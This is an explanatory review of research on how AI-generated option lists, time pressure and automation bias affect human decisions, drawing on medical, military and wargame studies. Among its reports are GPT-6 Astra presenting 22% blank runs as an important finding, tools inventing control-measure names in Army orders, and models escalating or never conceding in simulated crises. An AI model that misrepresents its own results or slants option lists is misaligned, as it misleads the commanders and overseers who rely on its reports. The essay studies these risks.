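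The models' preference for GPT-5's options is much larger, but the comparison is only descriptive, because the two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas. Perhaps the 143 dilemmas given to GPT-5 had better compromises. People chose the added options about equally often in both sets, which makes that less likely, but models may respond to differences that people ignore. The researchers could run a fairer test with the material they already have, because 13 models also wrote options for the 164 dilemmas that people had worked on. They could have the judges choose between human and model options for the same dilemma.

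If the preference is real, a model that both writes and ranks options could push human ideas down the list. Suppose a staff adds two plans to eight from a model, then asks the model to rank all ten. A commander with time to read three might never reach the staff's plans, even if one is the best. Having another company's model rank the plans might not help, because other companies' models also chose GPT-5's options more often. Rewriting all the plans in the same style would help if the models were responding to the wording, but not if they preferred the ideas.

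In separate tests of quality, two experts scored the options from people, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. The models' compromises scored 69 to 89 for having a clear trade-off rule, compared with 58 for people's. They also scored slightly higher for fitting the realities of the situation, at 82 to 87 compared with 80.

The paper describes a trade-off between structure and practicality, but this was mainly a difference between models. GPT-5's options had the best structure, while Claude's were usually more practical. Only Qwen's reframed options did worse than people's on feasibility in head-to-head comparisons. The human writers were graduates or graduate students who had about eight minutes per dilemma, so professionals in the relevant field might have done better. Nobody tried to carry out any of the options, and the paper mentions no deadline for choosing between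 them.

### How the request shapes the answer

The wording of a request can also steer the list. "How do we hold the bridge?" calls for plans to hold it, while "How do we protect the town?" also allows plans that involve giving up the bridge. A model should respond to this difference if the two questions reflect different goals, but a hurried commander may have written the first without meaning to rule anything out.

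There is good evidence that wording affects how models choose between options. In the MoralAltDataset study, the main prompt told models to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and likely to help resolve the conflict. Claude Opus 4.5 chose an added option 66% of the time with that prompt and 53% with a neutral one. GPT-4o chose one 56% of the time with the main prompt and 41% when the question mentioned only ethics.

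*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested how 12 models chose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. The requests included details about the buyer's situation, such as whether they were making a routine replacement or considering an upgrade. On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the details suggested pleasure as when they suggested practicality. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were not reliably less sensitive to these details.

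Some of this sensitivity is useful, because someone who asks for a treat probably wants something nicer. Sensitivity to whether the buyer pays with a gift card or from a bank account is harder to justify. The payment method had the smallest effect, but it still raised premium choices by 36%.

Both studies gave the models fixed options, so neither shows how the wording of a request affects the options a model writes. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same situation report with differently worded requests and comparing the plans it produces. Until then, a user with a minute to spare could ask twice, once for ways to carry out the current plan and once for ways to achieve the underlying goal.

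### Power over the list

Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, described how officials could leave a president with only one real option by placing it between two absurd ones. His joking example was a choice between nuclear war, present policy and surrender. The president formally decides, but the officials have already settled the outcome. The same worry applies to option generators, and the argument has four steps:

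1. A person in a hurry usually chooses from the options in front of them.
2. The contents, order and wording of a list affect which option they choose, even if the facts stay the same.
3. Whoever writes the list controls its contents, order and wording.
4. Whoever writes the list therefore makes part of the decision.

The first step is most convincing for novices, since experts often have a workable idea before they see a list. Laboratory experiments support the second well, but mostly for small choices made in seconds. The third is true even when nobody intends to steer anyone, because every list needs an order and wording. The conclusion follows, but "part" could mean a little or a lot. In the basket game, players did not take the suggestion almost two-thirds of the time.

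Leaving options out of a list gives its writer more power over the choice than arranging the options that remain. The list in Kissinger's example steers the president mainly because it omits every other serious policy, such as negotiation. A president who notices the omission can send the officials away to think again, but a commander with four minutes to decide may not have time.

No single list is ideal for everyone, even when its writer means well. Manski and Sheshinski analysed mathematically how a planner should design a set of options for people who sometimes choose badly. They found that the best design depends on what people want and how they tend to go wrong. A list that protects one commander from a common mistake could therefore leave out the right plan for another.

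Human staffs have always been able to steer commanders through the options they list and how they word them, and commanders have learned to live with it. A model needs special treatment only if it makes the problem worse, which it does most clearly through scale. A staff influences one commander, and other staffs may favour different options, whereas a widely used model could nudge thousands of people in the same direction at once. Shared training and doctrine make human staffs alike too, but in the earlier comparison of answers to the same prompts, people varied more than models did. An opponent with the same model could also use it to guess which plans a commander is likely to see.

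Models differ less clearly from Kissinger's officials in motive. The officials wanted a particular policy. A model has no budget or career to protect, but its training, its supplier's instructions or a crude scoring rule can still slant the list, and the supplier may have interests of its own. A commander who knows that an air force officer tends to suggest air strikes can allow for that, but a model's slant, such as a bias towards inaction, is harder to allow for if nobody has measured it.

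A model's influence is harder to see during a decision than a human staff's, but it can be easier to study afterwards. A commander can ask staff officers what they left out and judge whether they are being evasive. A model can also answer, but the reason it gives for an omission may not be the real one. But a system can keep every plan it discarded, and researchers can run the same emergency hundreds of times with the list reordered or reworded. They can't do that with human staff, who would remember the first run. These tests would reveal much of the steering, but someone has to run them before the emergency, since a commander with four minutes to decide has no time for them.

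## Following a wrong suggestion and missing what was not suggested

In the airport example, the machine lists B and C but omits the best airport, A. Suppose it also puts a star beside C. If the pilot flies to C because of the star, he has followed a wrong suggestion, which is over-reliance. If he sees that B is better than C and flies there without asking whether there is a third airport, he has considered only the listed options, which is fixation.

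The two mistakes require different checks. Comparing B and C closely will show that the wrong option is starred, but it will never reveal A. Experiments with AI advice have mostly measured over-reliance, and much of the evidence on what people fail to look for is decades older.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to treat a machine's output as infallible and stop looking for other information. Researchers first described it in aviation and divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In a commission error, someone adopts a wrong output without checking it. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Over-reliance on a suggested action is a commission error. Fixation on the listed options resembles an omission error. A commander may not consider withdrawing because no plan on the list involves it, just as a crew may not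 look at a gauge because no warning light came on.

Anchoring is the pull of the first piece of information on a later judgment. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number can draw people's estimates towards it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists, describe a common way to measure how far advice moves an estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

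The weight a person gives to advice is how far they move towards it, as a fraction of the gap between their first estimate and the advice. If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the machine's figure is 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the person adopted it completely. In earlier research, people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average. General practitioners who used an AI to assess cancer risk moved 54% of the way.

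A high weight doesn't prove that someone is biased. An irrelevant number deserves no weight, but if an adviser is independent and about as good as you are, it makes sense to move roughly halfway. The formula also divides by zero when the advice matches the first estimate. A popular variant uses only the sizes of the differences, so it doesn't distinguish movement towards the advice from movement away from it. If the pathologist reacted to the machine's 40% by dropping from 20% to 0%, the variant would give 0.33, as if she had partly followed the advice.

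### Three ways to count over-reliance

Someone choosing between two airports can't pick a point halfway between them, so studies of choices count how often people follow wrong advice, though not all in the same way. Suppose someone answers 100 puzzles and, after each answer, sees a machine's suggestion and may change their mind. On the 40 puzzles where the machine is wrong, the person's first answer is right 20 times, matches the machine's mistake 12 times and is wrong in some other way 8 times. After seeing the suggestions, the person switches to the machine's wrong answer in 6 of the 20 cases where they were first right and 2 of the 8 where they had made a different mistake.

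| How researchers count | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the machine, out of all wrong suggestions | (12 + 6 + 2) ÷ 40 | 50% |
| Switches from right to wrong, out of the wrong suggestions where the first answer was right | 6 ÷ 20 | 30% |
| Switches from right to wrong, out of all decisions | 6 ÷ 100 | 6% |

The first rate is the easiest to measure because it doesn't require recording people's answers before they see the advice, but it includes mistakes they would have made anyway. The second measures only the harm the advice did to people whose first answer was right. The third measures how often that harm occurs across all of a person's work, so it falls when the machine improves, even if people trust it just as much. People may therefore behave the same way in a study that reports a rate of 6% and one that reports 50%.

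### Prescribing medicine to aliens

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of whether hurry increases over-reliance, reported in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They asked members of the public to treat sick aliens by choosing one of the medicines on the screen. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules for which symptoms call for which medicine. The best medicine scored 1 point, another that worked but addressed fewer symptoms scored half a point, and the rest scored nothing.

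The researchers fixed the quality of the advice, so the results don't depend on the strengths of a particular AI system. The suggestion was the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. Each suggestion came with a short reason that participants could check against the rules. One group saw the suggestion along with the puzzle. A second group answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. A third got no help, and a fourth got a random mixture of the three arrangements.

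Two timers created the time pressure. One counted down the whole session. The other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien, then turned red and kept running. People could spend longer on one alien, but they would then treat fewer in total.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with timers in every other shift. Among those who saw the suggestion first, over-reliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. But people who had already worked a shift with timers kept hurrying after the timers were removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare.

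The second experiment avoided this problem. Its 316 participants each worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with none.

| Group | Average score, no timers → timers | Seconds per alien, no timers → timers | Over-reliance, no timers → timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | |
| Suggestion first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Suggestion after a first answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

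Time pressure clearly increased over-reliance when people saw the suggestion first. The increase was smaller, and only marginal, when they had to give their own answer before seeing it. Swaroop and colleagues explain this by anchoring, in which people start from the suggestion and work towards their own answer, stopping sooner when they are in a hurry.

These rates use the first of the three counting methods, so the advice may not have caused all of the increase. People without help also made more mistakes when hurried, and some of those mistakes would have matched the machine's by coincidence. But such matches would also have occurred in the group that answered first, and that group's rate rose by less than half as much. The rates also count choosing the second-best medicine as a failure. The machine suggested that medicine in half of its errors, and people could confirm that the medicine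 worked without noticing that another worked better.

People who followed the most bad suggestions in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too, and personality questionnaires barely predicted who they would be. The less trusting half of the participants outscored both the unaided group and the machine alone, while the more trusting half did not significantly outscore both. This difference is partly true by definition, since avoiding wrong suggestions raises a person's score, but it also held, with one marginal exception, when the researchers sorted people by their first-half behaviour and compared their second-half scores.

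The participants were laypeople solving unfamiliar logic puzzles. They had all the information in front of them and could see every medicine, whatever the machine suggested. The experiment therefore shows how people choose from a complete list when the machine suggests one item, but not how they choose when the best option is missing.

Deadlines also make people hand more work to language models. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four to build a small web application with AI tools of their choice. The researchers estimated that the tools saved the one-hour group 45% of the steps they would have needed without them, compared with 31% for the four-hour group. The one-hour group also reused more of the output directly. The study measured reliance rather than mistakes, and handing over a routine step may do no harm.

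### Doctors given wrong advice

Pathologists in a similar experiment relied on an image-detection model more when they were hurried, but time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgments more often. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, had 28 trained staff estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the same people repeated the task with the model's help. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

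An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, someone whose first estimate was correct switched to the wrong side, where the machine's estimate also was. Half of these cases occurred with the countdown and half without. The average error was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Time pressure could make these mistakes worse, but with so few cases and such a wide spread of errors, the difference may be due to chance.

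The machine improved the average estimate but did slightly more harm than good when people judged whether a sample was above or below 25%. They changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 29 cases and from right to wrong in 38. Some of these changes would probably have happened without the machine, because pathologists often disagree about such images and may judge the same image differently two weeks later. A group that repeated the task without help would have shown how many.

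The evidence that time pressure increased reliance is stronger across all the estimates. On the variant measure that runs from 0 to 1, reliance rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it. In their later analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the machine's estimate influenced the final estimate almost as much as the pathologist's own first estimate did. Staff who were more experienced relied on the machine less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone.

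People can make these mistakes far more often when a system has earned their trust. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. The share for very experienced readers fell less, from 82% to 46%.

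Language models can mislead doctors trained to use them. In a trial in Pakistan in summer 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 73% for this group and 85% for the other, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

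That average includes the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the errors did no harm in those cases, they must have lowered scores on the faulty cases by about 28 points. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not whether a model that errs half the time is worse than no model. Both groups had the same 75 minutes, so the trial can't isolate the effect of time pressure either.

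Other medical studies have found similar results. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased lists markedly reduced the benefit. Most randomised trials have used written cases, but *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based assistant that made suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient, and also found signs of over-reliance.

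In all these medical experiments, the machine offered estimates, ratings or diagnoses. None of the experiments gave doctors a list of possible treatments and measured which one they chose.

### Bad items in a list of suggestions

People who get a list can also go wrong by accepting bad items along with the good ones. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships every day for five days. For some participants, the model had access to earlier conversations or to their answers to a survey. At the end, everyone had to list alternative uses for a paperclip. An AI window offered 20 suggestions, ten of which the researchers had classed as impossible, including slicing loaves of bread and extending a wifi signal.

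Participants whose model had more information about them accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did. In an exploratory analysis, those whose model retained their conversations accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, about half a suggestion more per person. Feeling known by a machine may make people more open to its ideas without making them less careful.

The task is a weak measure of over-reliance for other reasons too. Some of the "impossible" uses are possible. A magnetised paperclip can serve as a compass needle, and people pick locks with paperclips. The payment rules also encouraged copying. Participants expected 10 cents for each valid use, and $2 more if they gave 20 and all were valid. Anyone who had given up on the $2 could add a doubtful suggestion and lose nothing, whereas a commander who carries out an impossible plan loses a great deal.

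In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people who used a chatbot with planted errors to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers set the time limits so that people would need the chatbot's help to finish. People who caught the errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently after verifying an answer. Those who missed the errors tended to skip that first reading and copy whole sections.

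Some of the people who were misled had hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question before accepting its error. Similarly, asking a model whether its plan is sound may not protect a commander who doubts it. These are correlations, though, and the habits may simply be more common among people who knew more or cared more about the task.

### What people don't notice is missing

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) showed how easily people overlook gaps in a diagram of reasons why a car won't start. The diagram was a fault tree, which sorts everything that could go wrong into branches. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one labelled "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

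Some people saw a tree with three of the main branches missing. The problems on those branches still happen, so people should have counted them under "all other problems". For example, if people who see the full tree attribute 30 cases to the three branches and 10 to "all other problems", people who see the shorter tree should put 40 cases under "all other problems". The actual participants raised that figure far too little and spread most of the missing cases over the branches they could see. Fischhoff and colleagues found this with experienced garage mechanics as well as students.

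Later work on this problem, which psychologists call pruning bias, found somewhat more benefit from expertise. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate than people who knew less, but they still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches. Knowledge seems to help people notice a gap, though not necessarily all of it.

The shorter fault tree still had a branch for everything else, but this reminder that the list was incomplete did little good. A line such as "other options may exist" at the bottom of a list of battle plans might do just as little. But the branches of a fault tree are hypotheses, and the participants were estimating their frequencies. Unlike someone estimating frequencies, a commander who dislikes every plan on a list has a reason to look for another.

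The evidence on generative AI comes from design. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) reports an experiment in which people sketched ideas in response to a brief that included an example design. Those who used an AI image generator showed more fixation. One reason was that they based their prompts on the brief and the example, so the generator gave them pictures of the ideas they had started with. The word "kind" appeared in 27 prompts and "chatbot" in 24. Others moved away from the example but copied the generator's images instead, which the paper calls fixation displacement.

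An option generator could reinforce a commander's misreading of a situation. If he describes the situation to the model as he sees it, the plans it returns will fit his description and may look like independent support for his view, when they mostly repeat it. This error is harder to escape than an ordinary gap in the options, because the list seems to confirm that nothing is missing.

None of these experiments both left the best option off a list and made people choose under a deadline. Participants in the alien puzzles had a time limit but always saw every medicine. Some items were missing from the fault trees, but nobody had to act on them. The study of physicians in Pakistan came closest, since a faulty recommendation may have lacked the correct diagnosis, but its scores don't separate doctors who accepted a wrong diagnosis from doctors who doubted it and failed to find the right one.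 There is good reason to expect fixation under time pressure, but these studies can't show how large the effect is.

A small change to the alien task would measure how often a list of suggestions makes people miss an option it omits. Researchers could show a list of three medicines that leaves out the best one, and let people type in any other medicine the rules allow. Some participants would have the list and some would not, with and without timers. If 40% of hurried people found the best medicine without the list and only 25% found it with the list, the list would have stopped 15 in every 100 from finding it. The unaided group is essential because some people would have missed the best medicine even without the list.

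### When accepting a suggestion is sensible

It can be reasonable to follow a suggestion that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a hurried person working alone would be right 55% of the time, and a model's suggestions are right 80% of the time. If the person can't tell which suggestions are wrong, they should accept all of them. Their over-reliance rate, the share of wrong suggestions they follow, will then be 100%, but they will be right 25 percentage points more often than they would be alone.

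Checking suggestions can improve accuracy, but it takes time. Suppose 80 of every 100 suggestions are right, and a three-minute check corrects half of the wrong ones without rejecting any right ones. A person who checks every suggestion then ends up right 90% of the time, rather than 80%. The check is worth making only if that ten-point gain in accuracy outweighs the three-minute delay.

To compare the gain in accuracy with the delay, suppose a right decision is worth 100 points more than a wrong one. Ten percentage points of accuracy are then worth 10 points on average. If each minute of delay subtracts 1 point, the three-minute check subtracts 3 and is well worth making. If each minute subtracts 5, the check subtracts 15 and the person should accept the suggestion at once. Under a hard deadline, the check subtracts nothing if it fits in the time left, but running over is disastrous.

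A person who can tell which suggestions are doubtful can do better still. If half the suggestions look doubtful, and that half includes 16 of the 20 wrong ones, checking only the doubtful half corrects eight errors and takes an average of 1.5 minutes per decision.

| What the person does | Right decisions | Wrong suggestions followed | Average time spent checking | Gain over accepting everything, at 1 point a minute | Gain at 5 points a minute |
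|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80% | 100% | None | 0 | 0 |
| Checks everything | 90% | 50% | 3 minutes | 7 | −5 |
| Checks the doubtful half | 88% | 60% | 1.5 minutes | 6.5 | 0.5 |

A model's confident wording is a poor guide to which of its suggestions to doubt. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, found that about 15% of the answers GPT-4o gave with strong certainty were wrong, and that its hedged answers were only slightly less accurate. Newer models may do better. Someone with a minute to spare may gain more from checking one fact that could make the plan fail, such as the fuel needed to reach an airport, than from rereading a confident explanation.

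The alien puzzles give this argument some support. Hurried people without help scored 0.51, and the machine alone scored 0.70, so relying on it was sensible. When the suggestion came first, time pressure raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points but lowered the score by only 0.03, and people spent little more than half as long on each alien. Under time pressure, people who saw the suggestion first earned roughly 1.1 points a minute, compared with 0.8 for people who had to answer first and 0.7 for people without help. That speed is valuable to a doctor with a queue of patients. A commander with ten minutes to make a single decision might benefit more from answering first, because people who did so scored slightly higher, though the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

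The argument depends on knowing how often the machine is right in similar cases. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row and had good reason to trust the eleventh, but nearly a third of the suggestions that followed were wrong. A staff that learns to trust a planning tool in exercises with tidy data could be in the same position when a real crisis begins. If the tool's accuracy falls from 80% to 40% in an unfamiliar emergency, accepting every suggestion becomes worse than working alone, and the staff may see no sign of the change on the screen.

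It can be sensible to stop looking for other options for the same reason. Suppose a commander has a workable plan and could spend three more minutes looking for one that is 10 points better, losing 1 point for each minute. If he has a 20% chance of finding it, the search gains 2 points on average and loses 3, so he should stop. If the chance is 50%, the search gains 5 points on average, and he should keep looking. In the earlier example, the experienced pilot did worse with the list because she stopped before she found airport A. If each minute had taken away 2 points instead of 1, she would have lost 20 points with the list and 24 without it, so stopping would have been the better choice.

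However, this calculation requires estimating how likely it is that a better option is missing, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that people underestimate this likelihood. Someone who weighs accuracy against delay perfectly can still stop looking too soon. The argument that reliance is rational is therefore stronger for accepting a suggestion than for trusting that a list is complete. People can learn a machine's error rate from its past mistakes, but they discover an omission only if somebody later finds the better option.

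### Rejecting suggestions that were right

Under-reliance, or rejecting good suggestions, is the opposite mistake. In the invented case, a person who ignores the machine and works alone is right 55% of the time instead of 80%. When the suggestion was good, they also spend limited time looking for an answer they had already been given.

Doctors have often gained less from a language model than its own performance would allow. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases, with or without access to a model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some of that gap may be due to under-reliance,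 but the physicians may also have asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did. The model is several generations old, so the size of the gap is out of date, but the finding that access to a good answer doesn't guarantee its use has held for more than one model.

Rosbach and colleagues noted that the pathologists, too, mostly kept to their own judgment when the machine contradicted it, whether the machine was right or wrong. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies have found algorithm aversion, a tendency to override a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. Some of their resistance is justified, because experts have better grounds than novices for trusting themselves. But a specialist facing an unfamiliar emergency may stay confident without having those better grounds.

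Time pressure can increase both mistakes at once. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right about half of them. In one condition, people earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

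The time limit made people who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT less likely to switch to the machine's answer when it was right and less likely to keep their own answer when it was wrong. They became worse at telling good advice from bad, though no more or less trusting overall. This was probably because they rushed, taking about 20 seconds per review compared with 30 when there was no limit. Earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely on machines more or less. This result suggests that they disagree partly because a single measure of reliance can rise, fall or stay level while people get worse at judging the advice.

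Reducing over-reliance can therefore make decisions worse if people also start rejecting good advice. Suppose a warning about AI errors leads the person in the invented case to reject half the wrong suggestions and find the right answer each time. Suppose it also leads them to reject one in five right suggestions and choose something worse. Of every 100 decisions, they get 64 right by accepting good advice and 10 by overruling bad advice. Their over-reliance rate has halved, but their accuracy has fallen from 80% to 74%. With a model that is right 80% of the time, this warning helps only if it makes them reject fewer than one in eight right suggestions.

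## Machine errors that differ from human errors

To reject bad suggestions without losing good ones, people need some idea of where their adviser tends to go wrong. They usually have this with a colleague. A commander who knows that one officer skims the last pages of long reports, and that another underestimates how long a convoy takes to form up, can check those things first. A language model may make mistakes in different places than a human colleague would.

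A non-human-like error is one that a human colleague would not expect, because of where it occurs, what it looks like or what caused it. A model might plan a difficult river crossing well and then send a supply truck over a bridge that its own plan has already destroyed, a surprising mistake for a planner that could handle the crossing. It might write a perfectly formatted order that refers to a checkpoint that doesn't exist. The cause may also have no human counterpart, as when a safety filter cut off one model's briefs mid-sentence in the MA-Bench tests.

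How often an error occurs is separate from whether people expect it. Staff officers often get travel times wrong, but somebody usually checks them because everybody knows this. If a model invents a checkpoint once in 500 orders, nobody is looking for the error. Expectations also change with experience, and a mistake that baffles a new user may be familiar to someone who has used the tool for a year. To tell whether an error is unlike those people make, researchers need to know how people do the same task, and several well-known studies lack that comparison.

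### False details in polished orders

A brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division used AI tools to help write its orders during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. *Artificial Staff, Human Command* (Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, 2026), written for West Point's Modern War Institute by captains on the brigade's staff, describes the rotation. In one case, the lead plans officer stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes while intelligence and fire support officers added details. A tool transcribed the discussion, and half an hour later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the Army's format. The staff finished three complete orders, each in about 23 hours, faster than most brigades manage in such training.

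The tools gave some units the wrong designations and inverted phase lines, which are lines on a map that units use to coordinate their progress. They also made up names for control measures, which are the lines, points and areas that a headquarters marks on a map. Their travel times were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains warn that any of these errors could have led a unit to miss a meeting with another or to fire on its own side.

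The brigade's section chiefs caught the errors because they treated everything the tools produced as unchecked. The article doesn't give the number of errors or how many a staff working without AI would have made. The captains had helped introduce the tools and considered the experiment a success, but they were open about these faults.

A tired officer might make most of these mistakes, but the invented names are less typical of human error. An officer who can't remember what a line is called will usually leave a gap or ask, whereas the tools supplied names that sounded right. Lajeunesse and colleagues call the wider problem "hidden confidence". When a person writes an order, neat formatting is some evidence of careful thought, because the person who formatted the order also thought it through. A language model formats a wrong order as neatly as a right one, so a reader who relies on formatting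 to judge its orders will be misled.

A long order can also contain an error even when almost every detail is right. If each of an order's 200 details has an independent 99% chance of being correct, the whole order has only about a 13% chance of being free of errors (0.99²⁰⁰). A similar pattern appears in AA-Briefcase, a test in which models work through office projects spread over thousands of files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met more of the grading criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

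Some false details are quick to test. If a plan allows 40 minutes for a column to drive 20 kilometres, the column must average 30 kilometres an hour. If it can manage only 15 on those roads, it will arrive 40 minutes late. An officer can work this out without rereading the plan.

The section chiefs could also check the orders against the original material. The officers had designed the operation themselves rather than asking the AI for courses of action, so a phase line that appeared only in the order was plainly a mistake. This check is much harder when the AI proposes the plan, because a new plan may legitimately need new phase lines. The reviewer then has to judge whether a line makes sense on the ground, which takes longer than looking for it in the original material.

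Simple errors and hallucinations may be getting rarer. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the newest Claude model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but no longer for these reasons, which makes its weaknesses harder to describe. That is one experienced user's judgment after early access to the model. But a mistake by GPT-6 Astra fits his description. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI asked Astra to run a small experiment on other models. Astra gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing, and it then presented these blanks as an important finding about what the other models could do. Checking names and numbers wouldn't have caught the mistake, because the 22% was accurate and only the explanation was wrong.

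### Preferences for force and for inaction

A list of options can be factually correct and still favour one kind of action. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models play the leaders of invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Of these crisis studies, it gives the best evidence that the models' tendency differs from that of humans, because people played the same game.

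Newer models still show some of these patterns. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models including GPT-5.2 played the leaders of opposing states in simulated nuclear crises. They readily threatened to use nuclear weapons, used tactical ones less often and rarely reached all-out nuclear war. In two games that ended in all-out war, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action, which a random element in the simulation escalated.

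The models never made even a symbolic concession when they were losing. If they de-escalated, they only reduced the violence. Human leaders sometimes make concessions. To end the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, while the United States promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. If a model with this tendency drafted a president's options, it might list several ways to apply pressure and leave out a negotiated deal.

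*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give consistent advice. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis. In those, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose from five options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording, and gave each version five times to each of eight models, shuffling the options each time.

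Every model selected the use of nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers on escalation, and threats in 8% to 22%. But the same model often gave different answers to the same question.

| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, others not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
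| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All eight | 43% | 24% |

A commander who asks a model a question only once can't see that its answers vary, and getting the same answer twice is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one answer out of five on average, two answers to the same question will differ on that point only 32% of the time, and five answers will include a disagreement 67% of the time.

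People are inconsistent too. Pathologists can judge the same image differently two weeks later, and the experiments on tumour cells had to allow for this. However, a staff officer who recommended a blockade ten minutes ago will remember it, and will usually explain a change of mind. A model starting a new conversation has no record of its earlier answer, and its new answer can differ by chance alone. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their study can't show whether experts would have been more consistent.

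A single correction for bias wouldn't work. Gemini was the model most likely to choose no escalation (58% of its answers), but also the most likely to choose nuclear use (1.9%). Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it turned down arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven. A commander who learned to discount advice from the most aggressive model in one kind of decision could discount the wrong model in another.

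Some of the variation may be good advice. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Real countries have different nuclear policies, and some, such as Pakistan, threaten early use to deter a conventional attack. In a sample of answers that the researchers examined closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its no-first-use policy. These scenarios have no correct answers, so a preference is an error only when it works against the decision-maker's goals.

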